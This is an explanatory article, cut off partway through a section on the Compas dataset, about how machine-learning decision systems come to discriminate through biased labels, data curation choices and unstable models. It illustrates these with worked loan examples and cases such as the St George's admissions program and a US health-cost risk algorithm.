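# How machine learning comes to discriminate: biased data, biased curation and unstable models

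## Discrimination by a learned model and the three places it enters

Machine learning builds a computer program from examples instead of hand-written rules. Banks, employers, insurers and police forces use such programs to decide, or help staff decide, who gets a loan or a job interview and which streets get extra patrols. These programs can treat groups of people unequally even if none of their builders intended it. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020) calls this unequal treatment digital discrimination and names policing and credit scoring among the fields where researchers have found it.

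The unequal treatment can come from three places. The data may record past discrimination. The people who select, label and clean the data may introduce it. The model itself may also be at fault, either because it relies on a faulty rule of thumb or because a slight change in the data would have produced a quite different model.

### From past loans to a decision rule

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, contrasts machine learning with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, for which specialists had to supply the knowledge. Any discriminatory rule in an expert system was written by somebody, whereas a learned model can acquire one that nobody wrote. It therefore helps to examine how such a rule arises.

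Suppose a bank wants to automate its decisions on personal loans and has records of 20,000 past loans. Each record has facts from the application form, such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode. These are the *features*. Each record also shows whether the borrower repaid, and this recorded outcome is the *label*. Supervised learning uses these records to search for a formula that predicts the label from the features.

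Lenders differ in the range of data they use as features. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) describes three kinds of credit-scoring model: traditional models, which use loan and repayment history; models that add regular payments such as utility bills and phone contracts; and newer models that use shopping habits, social media profiles and location data. Lenddo, a lender of the newer kind, asked applicants for their Facebook logins, and consumer advocates say it refused credit to people with a Facebook friend who had repaid a Lenddo loan late.

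A common formula for a yes-or-no label is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature $x_1,\dots,x_k$ by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1x_1+\dots+w_kx_k)}}$$

The bank reads $p(x)$ as the probability that an applicant with features $x$ will repay. To find good weights, it needs a *loss function*, which measures how bad any given set of weights is. The usual choice here assigns a loss of $-\ln p(x)$ to a loan that the borrower repaid and $-\ln(1-p(x))$ to a default. If the formula gave a borrower a 0.9 chance of repaying, the loss is about 0.11 if the borrower repaid and about 2.3 if the borrower defaulted. Fitting, or training, is then an optimisation problem in which a computer adjusts the weights to make the average loss over all 20,000 loans as small as possible.

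To turn the probability of repayment, $p$, into a decision, the bank has to set a threshold. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses four, lending breaks even when $p-4(1-p)=0$, or $p=0.8$. The bank approves everyone at or above that threshold.

The loss function averages over all the loans, regardless of who the borrowers are. If one group took out only 5 per cent of the loans, the weights with the lowest average loss may fit the other 95 per cent well and the small group badly. Chiodo also points out that people choose both the training data and the cost function (another name for the loss function), so two developers can produce different algorithms for the same stated aim from the same data.

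### What counts as discrimination

A *protected characteristic* is an attribute, such as ethnicity or sex, that the law forbids or limits as a basis for unequal treatment. The list varies by country and by field. A European Union directive from 2000 covers race and ethnic origin, and the employment provisions of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 also cover sex and religion. A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic. Place of residence is a proxy for ethnicity wherever ethnic groups tend to live in different districts. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds the name on a résumé and browsing history, which can reveal gender even after a developer has deleted gender from the data.

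*Direct discrimination* means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, as the bank would if it subtracted points for ethnicity. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group without sufficient justification. Suppose the bank refuses everyone who has lived at their current address for less than three years. The rule does not mention ethnicity, but it shuts out many recent immigrants, and the bank would need to show a good enough reason for it. Saying that it meant no harm would not help the bank. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) matches the British term "indirect discrimination" with the American term "disparate impact".

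Bias is distinct from discrimination. Statisticians define it as a systematic deviation of an estimate from the true value. Ferrer and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any deviation from a standard, and note that no program could classify anything without it. Their example is a hiring algorithm that favours young applicants. The algorithm is biased towards youth, but it discriminates only if the job does not justify the preference. The ratio of young to old recruits cannot show whether the preference is justified.

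A model can also discriminate without statistical bias. *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* (Pappadà and Pauli, 2022) describes a credit model whose data include applicants' race but not their education. Education is related to both repayment and race, so the fitted model may use race as a stand-in for education. Its predictions could be right on average for every group, but a well-educated applicant from the group with less schooling would still get a lower score because of race.

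### The approval gap and the opportunity gap

Two measures put numbers on unequal treatment. The *approval gap* is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions (the technical name is demographic parity difference). The *opportunity gap* is the same difference counted only among people who truly qualify (equal opportunity difference). Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval, $Y=1$ for an applicant who would in fact repay, and $S$ for the applicant's group:

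$$\text{approval gap}=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid S=A)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid S=B)$$

$$\text{opportunity gap}=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,S=A)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,S=B)$$

Now let the bank have 200 new applicants, half from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 40 |
| Approved | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and approved | 45 | 28 |

The approval rates are 60 and 40 per cent, so the approval gap is 20 points. Among the qualified, the bank approves 45 out of 50 in group A, or 90 per cent, and 28 out of 40 in group B, or 70 per cent, so the opportunity gap is also 20 points. The two gaps are equal only by coincidence. A bank with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 50 qualified people in group A and the 40 in group B, which would leave an approval gap of 10 points and no opportunity gap.

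In this example, 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other qualify. When base rates differ like this, no algorithm can satisfy three common fairness measures at once: equal approval rates, equal error rates (equalized odds) and an equal share of qualified people among those approved (predictive parity). Chiodo compares this impossibility to Arrow's theorem on voting.

So somebody has to choose, and Pappadà and Pauli regard the choice as a matter for ethics or law. Requiring equal approval rates treats groups equally when they may not be equal, which can seem unjust to an individual who loses out. Comparing only people with the same qualifications accepts the present differences between the groups, which past discrimination may have produced.

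The opportunity gap is also hard to measure in practice, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would not know that it turned away 5 qualified applicants in group A and 12 in group B. *Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms* (2021), which deals with banking, concludes that fairness cannot be measured without information on all outcomes. That is too strong for the approval gap, which requires only a count of approvals, but it is right for the opportunity gap unless the bank can estimate the missing outcomes.

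Both numbers describe outcomes, and *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* observes that a check on outcomes does not establish their cause. The cause matters to the legal argument, where a business may plead necessity, and to the choice of remedy.

### Three sources

The bank's 20 points may come from data that record past discrimination. If loan officers used to charge people in group B higher interest than equally creditworthy borrowers in group A, more of group B will have defaulted, and the fitted weights will reproduce the difference. If the bank trains on its officers' past decisions instead of on repayment, the problem is label bias, meaning that the labels are systematically wrong for one group or measure the wrong thing.

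Discrimination can also enter through *curation*, the choices about which data to collect, how to label them, and what to clean, merge or filter out. For example, an analyst who drops every loan application with a gap in its address history will remove many recent immigrants from the training data, even if no loan officer ever treated them badly.

The fault can also be in the model. A developer may build in the rule of thumb that a longer credit history means a safer borrower, which could hold for people who grew up in the country but fail for people who arrived at thirty. The training problem may also be unstable, so that swapping a few hundred of the 20,000 loans for others and refitting reverses the decision on many applicants. Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if its solution exists, is unique and depends continuously on the data, and *On the Necessity of Metalearning* (2024) argues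 that naive set-ups of real learning problems are not well-posed. Instability by itself makes decisions arbitrary, and it becomes discrimination when the reversals fall more heavily on one group.

These causes are best kept apart because each can occur without the others. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes models that settle on an erroneous association and still score well, as long as the same association runs through both the training data and the data developers use to check the model. Convergence shows only that a model has adapted to its data, which may themselves be inaccurate. If a bank refits its model ten times and gets the same decisions each time, it has evidence that the model is stable, but it still doesn't know whether the past loan decisions in its data were biased.

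*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) contains a synthetic example in which the training and test data come from the same distribution and no bias is added to the training data. Linear regression, one of the simplest methods, still discriminates between the two groups of applicants, and would do so even with infinite data. The example refutes the common assumption that a model's discrimination must come from the data, but because it is constructed, it doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

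These three headings are one way of sorting the causes, and other writers sort them differently. *Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms* has only two, data bias and algorithmic bias. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) divides data faults into incorrect data, missing relevant features and missing cases. Perhaps the closest scheme to this one is in Chiodo and Müller's *Manifesto for the Responsible Development of Mathematical Works* (2023), which treats collecting data, manipulating data and choosing what to optimise as separate stages of a project. Separating past discrimination from curation is clearly useful because it distinguishes what a bank inherited from what its present staff did.

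### Barocas and Selbst's five routes

*Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a 2016 article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst that Zuiderveen Borgesius calls seminal, sets out the best-known scheme. It lists five ways a system can discriminate without anyone intending it: through the definition of the target, the labelling of the training data, the collection of that data, the choice of features, and proxies.

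The target is the outcome that the builders want to predict, and choosing it counts as curation in the three-way division. The choice is easy for a spam filter because people roughly agree on which messages are spam, but they disagree about what makes a good employee. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, traffic and late trains will delay them more often, and they will score worse even if they outperform their colleagues in everything else. The bank makes a similar choice when it decides whether a single missed instalment counts as a default.

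Labelling and data collection can each reflect past discrimination or curation. The decisions of former loan officers are a record of past discrimination, while labels that the bank's own project team attaches are curation. Police records can involve both. Officers who concentrate on certain neighbourhoods over-represent them in their files, and a developer who trains a model on those files chooses to trust them. Feature selection is also curation, because it determines which facts about people enter the data. A bank that records mortgage payments but ignores years of punctual rent payments leaves out evidence in favour of renters.

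Proxies fit none of the three headings. A postcode can carry discrimination from any source to people whose ethnicity the bank never recorded. Barocas and Selbst are right to list proxies separately, because a bank that reads their list will know that deleting the ethnicity column is not enough. But an auditor who finds that postcode drives the refusals still has to find out why the model gives it so much weight. The cause could be old lending practices, an analyst's filter or a crude model.

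The five routes roughly follow the steps of assembling a dataset, and they show how many consequential decisions people make before fitting begins, but they leave out the fitting itself. A bank could have a sensible target, sound labels, a fair sample and well-chosen features, and still refuse an applicant because of which loans happened to be in the sample. The three-way division covers this case. It also matches causes to remedies more closely, because an unstable training problem remains after the labels are corrected, and adding loans with the same wrong labels does not fix the labelling.

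Some cases fall outside the three-way division. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds a sixth route to the five unintended ones, the deliberate use of a system to discriminate. Ferrer and colleagues add bias in usage, which arises when an organisation applies a model to people or purposes it was not designed for. A lender that fits its model on borrowers in one country and then uses it on applicants in another may have accurate data, careful analysts and a stable model, and still misjudge those applicants.

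## Training data that record past discrimination

A bank that trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions relies on those decisions being fair. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) cites an experiment by Brock and De Haas in which more than 300 Turkish loan officers treated female applicants worse than men with identical profiles. If officers like these made the bank's past decisions, some qualified women are labelled "refused" in its records, and a model that fits the records well will reproduce those errors.

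### From wrong refusals to lower scores

Let $Y=1$ again mean that an applicant truly qualifies, and let $Y'=1$ mean that the officers approved the application. Suppose the officers refuse everyone who does not qualify and approve every qualified person in group A, but wrongly refuse a share $f$ of the qualified people in group B. An applicant in group B with features $x$ then gets an approval only by qualifying and also escaping a wrong refusal:

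$$P(Y'=1\mid x,S=B)=(1-f)\,P(Y=1\mid x,S=B)$$

An accurate model learns the left-hand side, because the loss function measures agreement with the recorded labels. With $f=0.2$, a person whose true chance of qualifying is 0.6 scores 0.48. At a threshold of 0.5, the model refuses this person and approves someone in group A with the same features. More records from the same officers would only make the estimate of 0.48 more precise.

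An applicant in group B needs a true chance of at least the threshold divided by $1-f$, so the same amount of past discrimination does far more harm when the threshold is high. At a threshold of 0.5, the required chance is 0.625. At the lending threshold of 0.8 from the earlier example, it is 1, so the bank would reject everyone in group B who was not certain to repay.

The model also changes who is wrongly refused. The officers turned away one qualified person in five, at random. At a threshold of 0.5, the model turns away everyone in group B whose true chance lies between 0.5 and 0.625, and nobody above that. Wrong refusals would rise from 20 to 100 per cent if everyone in the group had a true chance of 0.6, but would fall to zero if everyone had a true chance of 0.9, since they would all score 0.72.

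### What a blind model needs

A blind model, trained without the protected characteristic, cannot apply a different factor to each group. It learns an average over the people who share the same features. Let $q(x)$ be the share of people with features $x$ who belong to group B, and assume that people with the same features are equally likely to qualify whichever group they belong to. The blind model then learns

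$$P(Y'=1\mid x)=\bigl(1-f\,q(x)\bigr)\,P(Y=1\mid x)$$

If the features reveal nothing about group membership and the two groups are the same size, $q(x)$ is 0.5 for everybody. The officers' discrimination then slightly lowers every applicant's score. A person with a true chance of 0.6 scores 0.54 in either group and passes.

Suppose the model also uses postcode, and group B makes up nine out of ten residents in some districts and one out of ten elsewhere. The same person scores 0.492 in a group B district and 0.588 elsewhere. The blind model rejects the residents of the group B districts, including the few members of group A who live there. A blind model can therefore reproduce the officers' unequal treatment only if other features indicate a person's group.

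In a case from 2018, Amazon's hiring tool learned that the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", predicted rejection, as did the names of two all-women's colleges, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The overview calls Amazon's data accurate, and the files did correctly record whom the company had hired, but they were a poor record of who could do the job.

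### The medical school that automated its selection panel

The classic case of labels that copy human decisions began in the 1970s, when Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, started writing a program to screen applications. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that the school's assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants based on their written applications, and that about 70 per cent of those interviewed got an offer. The written stage therefore decided the outcome for most applicants. Franglen hoped to save time and make the process more consistent.

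*A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), described how Franglen studied the way staff selected applicants and wrote a program based on what he found. He modified it until, in 1979, its gradings had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program derived it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, the program could deduct 15 points for a non-European name and deducted an average of three points for being a woman.

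The lecturer Joe Collier came across the program in use in November 1986. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls asking an administrator to enter one applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19, which meant an interview, to 37, which meant rejection. Higher scores were worse on the scale Collier saw, and the 18-point increase equals the sum of the two penalties.

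Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. In February 1988 a minister told the UK Parliament that the school accepted the findings and had revised its admissions procedures. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

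According to the editorial, Franglen wrote the program's rules and adjusted them by hand, which makes it closer to an expert system than to the system trained on old admission files that Zuiderveen Borgesius describes. The case is still a fair model of label bias, because Franglen was trying to match the panel's decisions, just as a model is fitted to agree with its labels. But the program discriminated directly, by working out each applicant's race and marking people down for it, so it is a poor example of hidden proxies.

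The school's administrators took the high agreement as proof that the program could replace the panel. But the panel was biased, so the agreement partly reflected how well the program had copied that bias. *A Blot on the Profession* stresses that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system", and reports that 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European-sounding names, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. St George's may have been fairer than schools that had no program for investigators to examine.

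The commission also recommended that the national application form include a question about racial origin. Without that information, nobody could compare a group's share of places with its share of applicants.

### Health costs used as a measure of health

Labels can be wrong for one group even if no person judged anybody. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) distinguishes human labelling bias, in which the people who assign the labels disfavour a group, from a construct gap, in which the label measures something other than the quantity of interest. Both can occur together, as when a firm measures skill by promotions. The firm has a construct gap because promotion is not the same as skill, and it may also have human labelling bias because managers decide whom to promote.

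In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented a construct gap in a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict health care costs. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. Most earlier researchers had to study such programs from outside, but this team had the inputs, the scores and data on later health for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

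The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The cause was unequal access to care, so the health system spends less on a Black patient than on an equally sick White one. On average, Black patients in the study had 58 per cent more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12 per cent more ($8,442 against $7,540). They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits.

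Simple checks would have missed the problem. Black patients had a slightly higher average risk score than White patients, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. They made up about 12 per cent of the sample but 18 per cent of the people in the programme, so they were approved at a higher rate. The predictions of cost were about equally good for both groups. The team found the bias only by comparing risk scores with actual illness, which it could do because it had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills.

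Later research returned to this case. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, from September 2025, examined whether a developer could have caught the error early. Using a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, it compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible labels. Its measure, AEquity, identified the least biased of the three even in small samples. This helps only if the developer has already collected a better label than billing data can provide. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, from 2024, used the same problem to examine which features a model should have when its labels are biased.

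### Arrests, patrols and outcomes that nobody sees

When a model guides police decisions, those decisions produce the labels for the next model. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that predictions based on lopsided police records can amplify the imbalance by sending officers back to the same places.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, and each patrol records five offences a month. A police force that sends six patrols to the first district and four to the second will record 30 offences in the first and 20 in the second. If it assigns the next month's patrols in proportion to recorded crime, it will again send six and four. Collecting more records this way never corrects the original mistake. If the force instead moves one patrol each month to the district with more recorded crime, after four months the second district will have no patrols and no recorded crime.

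These figures are based on the assumption that officers record only the crimes they come across themselves. Adding crimes that victims report would weaken the loop, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists data from outside the loop as one remedy.

A bank creates its own labels differently, because it sees repayment only from the applicants it approves. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that a model trained on the approved loans can favour the group that loan officers were prejudiced against. Suppose officers form an impression of each applicant's reliability that never enters the file. They lend to people in group A whom they judge at least 80 per cent likely to repay, but require 90 per cent from group B. Among borrowers with identical files, those in group B will then repay more often, so a model that predicts repayment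 will score group B higher.

This reversal requires that the model predict the true outcome, measured without bias, and that the data exclude the people the officers turned away. The familiar result returns if the model predicts the officers' decisions, as at St George's, or if the data count everyone who was passed over as a zero. Patrol records come close to the second case, since they record a street without patrols as a street without crime. The higher interest for group B in the earlier example would violate the requirement that the outcome be measured without bias.

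*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes a standard correction for selective labels. The bank gives every applicant some chance of approval, however small, and divides the loss on each loan by the probability with which it approved that applicant. A borrower who had a one in ten chance of approval counts ten times, to represent nine similar people whom the bank refused. The correction doesn't fix labels that are themselves wrong, and it costs money because the bank must knowingly make some loans it expects to lose on.

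### An experiment with three kinds of data bias

The cases above show that biased labels cause harm, but not how that harm compares with the harm from other faults in the data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues compare them experimentally in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. Their main conclusion, given in a short version of the study, *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, is that a shortage of data on a disadvantaged group matters less than people commonly say, and label bias combined with proxies matters much more.

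The experiments used seven datasets. Five are tables, each used to predict one outcome: Adult (whether a person earns over $50,000), Compas (whether a defendant reoffends within two years), Crime (whether a community has a high rate of violent crime), Folktables (whether a person is employed) and German (whether a borrower is a good credit risk). The other two, NIH and Fitzpatrick17k, contain chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. The team used Adult twice, once for gender and once for marital status, for eight comparisons in total. It trained logistic regression, random forests and support vector classifiers on the tables, and a neural network on each set of images. All the models were blind, and none had a fairness correction.

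The team damaged the training data in controlled ways and left the test data unchanged. To create underrepresentation, it deleted 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the disadvantaged group. To create label bias, it flipped the same percentages of that group's positive labels to negative. The share flipped is $f$ in the formula above. The team repeated every experiment ten times.

The team measured the strength of the proxies by training a second model to guess the protected characteristic from the other features. The score is the probability that this model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means that the features reveal the group completely. The team then weakened the proxies by removing the most revealing features one at a time.

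The table gives the opportunity gap in percentage points, for logistic regression on the tables and the neural networks on the images.

| Dataset and characteristic | Proxy strength | Original data | Group deleted | 20% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Compas, ethnicity | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
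| Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables, ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German, age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| NIH, gender | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Deleting 80 per cent of the disadvantaged group changed the gap by at most three points. Deleting the whole group increased the gap by a statistically significant amount only for gender in the Adult and NIH datasets. A blind model applies one rule to everybody, so a rule learned from the majority will work well enough for the minority if the same features predict the outcome in both groups.

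The finding holds less well when a group is missing entirely than when it is underrepresented, because removing a whole group can greatly widen or narrow the gap. With a random forest, deleting all women from the Adult dataset raised the gap between men and women from 10 to 30 points, while deleting all unmarried people cut the gap between married and unmarried people from 31 to 16. Only 7 per cent of unmarried people in the dataset earn over $50,000, against 45 per cent of married people. A model trained without unmarried people probably cannot learn to associate signs of being unmarried with low income.

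Flipped labels had a larger effect. In the Adult dataset, the logistic regression originally recognised 53 per cent of the women who earned over $50,000. That fell to 40 per cent with a fifth of the labels flipped and to 5 per cent with all of them flipped, while the rate for men stayed at about 60 per cent. Even flipping a fifth of the labels significantly widened the gap in four of the eight comparisons.

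On Compas, the model became much worse at identifying non-reoffenders in both groups, although the dataset looks like an exception because the gap between them barely moved. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports that with every label flipped, the share of non-reoffenders correctly classified fell from 68 to 7 per cent among African-American defendants and from 85 to 22 per cent among white defendants. The support vector classifier correctly classified no non-reoffenders in either group, so its opportunity gap was zero, and an auditor who looked only at the gap would have called it fair.

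The formula for blind models explains this pattern. The features in Compas are weak predictors of ethnicity, so the model spreads the penalty over both groups. African-American defendants make up 40 per cent of the data. If $q(x)$ were 0.4 for everyone and all their favourable labels were flipped, a person would need a true chance of a favourable outcome of 0.83, rather than 0.5, to get a favourable prediction. In Folktables the proxies are about as weak, but the disadvantaged group makes up only 11 per cent of the data, and the same calculation gives 0.56. The small effect in Folktables is therefore partly due to the group's size, as well as to weak proxies.

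Comparing datasets that have strong proxies with datasets that have weak ones is not conclusive, because datasets also differ in many other ways. Removing features from a single dataset gives better evidence. As the team cut the Adult dataset from 13 features to 5, proxy strength for gender fell from 0.93 to 0.56, and flipped labels widened the gap less and less.

The study also suggests that if labels are slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data altogether, but this claim deserves caution. With a fifth of the labels flipped, leaving the group out shrank the gap in six of the eight comparisons. In most of those six, though, the change was smaller than its standard deviation. The gap shrank by 11 points in Crime and 9 in German, for example, both with a standard deviation of 17. Only for marital status was the change clearly larger than the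 noise, and there the gap shrank even without flipped labels.

### How far flipped labels resemble real discrimination

The experiments show what happens when labels are wrong at random, but people making real decisions seldom err at random. At St George's, a 15-point penalty made no difference to an applicant who was 30 points above the cut-off, but it led to the rejection of every penalised applicant who was less than 15 points above it. Random flipping rejects strong and borderline applicants at the same rate.

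Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, model discrimination as this kind of additive penalty. In their example, a fair clerk sets an interest rate based on the applicant's salary, while a prejudiced clerk adds a surcharge based on race, or on zip code or first name when online applications omit race. Like Ceccon's team, they hold that a model trained on biased decisions should be judged by its performance on unbiased ones.

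A model can learn a fixed penalty almost exactly, because the penalty always affects the same people, and it will then refuse the people the panel refused. Random flips partly average out. With $f=0.2$, a qualified person whose true chance is 0.95 still scores 0.76 and passes a threshold of 0.5. Flipping therefore understates the harm of a fixed penalty with the same number of victims when most qualified people are clear cases, but can overstate it when many are borderline.

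St George's interviewed about a quarter of its 2,000 applicants, or 500 people, and wrongly turned away up to 60 more. Those 60 would be about 11 per cent of the applicants who deserved an interview, and the share was higher within the groups that were penalised. The columns with a fifth of the labels flipped are therefore the realistic ones, and those with 80 or 100 per cent flipped are a stress test. With a fifth flipped, label bias is still a serious problem, but it did not show up reliably in every dataset.

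Flipping also works in only one direction, so it never gives a positive label to an unqualified member of the favoured group, as a biased panel might. The labels it starts from may already be biased. The study's "unbiased" test data are a random sample of the original dataset, and the original Compas labels depend on which defendants the police caught again. An $f$ of zero means no added bias, so the experiments measure the effect of adding bias to whatever the labels already contain.

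*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) looks for a limited number of training labels whose reversal, after retraining, would change the decision on one individual. Trying every combination is impractical because there are about $3\times10^{36}$ ways to choose ten loans out of 20,000. The method instead approximates the neural network with linear regression to estimate which labels have the most influence, and retrains the network only for promising candidates. A refused applicant could then ask the bank to recheck those few past decisions. The bank would have to establish from the old files whether they were discriminatory.

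## Choices made in selecting, labelling and filtering the data

Accurate records can still produce a misleading training set. Suppose every entry in the bank's 20,000 loan files is correct and no loan officer ever treated group B unfairly. An analyst still has to decide which loans to use, how to handle gaps in the files, and how to turn each repayment history into a yes-or-no label. Any of these choices can make the training data misrepresent one group's borrowers.

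Whether a deletion does this depends mostly on how it relates to the outcome. Let $r_1(x)$ be the share of repaid loans with features $x$ that the analyst keeps, and $r_0(x)$ the share of defaulted loans. By Bayes' rule, the odds of repayment in the remaining data are

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x,\text{kept})}{P(Y=0\mid x,\text{kept})}=\frac{r_1(x)}{r_0(x)}\cdot\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}$$

If the analyst discards half of group B's loans at random, half of the repaid loans and half of the defaults remain, so the odds of repayment stay the same. With fewer examples, the model estimates the group's chances of repayment less precisely, but it does not tend to underrate them. This helps explain why Ceccon's team found little harm from underrepresentation alone. But if the analyst discards a larger share of repaid loans than of defaults, the model will underrate the group no matter how many loans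 remain.

### Deleting incomplete records

In the earlier example, an analyst deletes every loan with a gap in the borrower's address history. Suppose 16,000 of the loans went to group A and 4,000 to group B, which includes many recent immigrants, and the rule removes 5 per cent of group A's loans and 40 per cent of group B's. Suppose also that the bank's collections staff fill in missing addresses when they trace borrowers who have stopped paying, so most of the remaining gaps are in the files of people who repaid.

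| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in the files | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Repaid | 14,400 (90%) | 3,400 (85%) |
| Repaid loans with a gap | 780 | 1,540 |
| Defaulted loans with a gap | 20 | 60 |
| Loans left after deletion | 15,200 | 2,400 |
| Repaid, among those left | 13,620 (89.6%) | 1,860 (77.5%) |

Group B's share of the data falls from 20 to 14 per cent, but the damage comes from the drop in its repayment rate, from 85 to 77.5 per cent. Group A's rate hardly changes. Because the bank's threshold is 80 per cent, a model that recognises group B by postcode would now refuse the group's typical borrower. Group B's rate would have stayed at 85 per cent if gaps had been equally common among repaid and defaulted loans.

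A developer may make this choice without noticing. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) points out that many machine learning libraries delete or replace missing values by default. The usual alternative to deletion is imputation, which fills each gap with a plausible value, such as the column's average, or with a marker for "missing". The bank needs such a method anyway, because it cannot drop a new applicant whose form has a gap.

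### Automated cleaning

Companies that retrain their models every night cannot check each record by hand, so they leave the cleaning to software. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues tested how this affects fairness by training and evaluating 26,400 models on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. Incomplete records were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of the six comparisons by sex, race or age. Other suspected errors showed no consistent pattern.

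The team tested three kinds of cleaning. For missing values, it compared filling them in (imputation) with deleting incomplete rows from the training data. For outliers, it replaced extreme numbers with a typical value. For suspected label errors, it used a program that learns from the data which labels look wrong, then flipped those labels. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each kind of cleaning made a statistically significant difference, for groups defined by a single characteristic.

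| Cleaning | Comparisons | Accuracy better / worse | Opportunity gap better / worse | Predictive parity better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing values | 108 | 44 / 13 | 15 / 37 | 31 / 22 |
| Replacing outliers | 189 | 22 / 48 | 4 / 49 | 15 / 24 |
| Flipping suspect labels | 21 | 62 / 24 | 81 / 5 | 33 / 48 |

In the first row, filling in missing values worsened the opportunity gap more than twice as often as it improved it, so deleting incomplete records was often fairer. This is consistent with the bank example, because deletion does much less harm without that example's assumption that values are missing less often among defaulters. The result also depended on how the team defined the groups. Between people with two advantages and people with two disadvantages, such as white men and Black women, filling in missing values improved the opportunity gap slightly more often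 than it worsened it (28 per cent against 22 per cent).

Replacing outliers is the hardest to justify, since it lowered accuracy in almost half the comparisons. One common rule takes the range covered by the middle half of the data and flags any value that lies more than 1.5 times the width of that range above or below it. If the middle half of borrowers have been in their jobs for 4 to 10 years, the rule flags everyone with more than 19 years and may replace the figure with 7. This removes accurate evidence in the borrower's favour. The rule worsened fairness in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for a rule that flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean.

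The good result for flipped labels needs careful interpretation because Guha and colleagues left the test labels unchanged. They therefore measured the improvement against the recorded outcomes, whether or not those were fair. The program that looks for errors also learns from the same records, so if loan officers had refused most qualified women, it could flag the few approvals as errors and flip them to refusals.

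These findings don't justify leaving errors in the data. In 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, characteristic, error type and fairness measure, at least one cleaning technique did not worsen fairness, and in 23 at least one improved it. Developers can usually find an acceptable technique by comparing how several affect each group, but they may well pick a harmful one if they check only accuracy.

### A sample with too many reoffenders

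Sampling can go wrong in the same way as deletion, and the Compas data contain a well-documented case. ProPublica, a US news organisation, assembled the data in 2016 to investigate a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and collected records of their later arrests up to the end of March 2016. Fairness researchers then adopted the processed files as a standard test.

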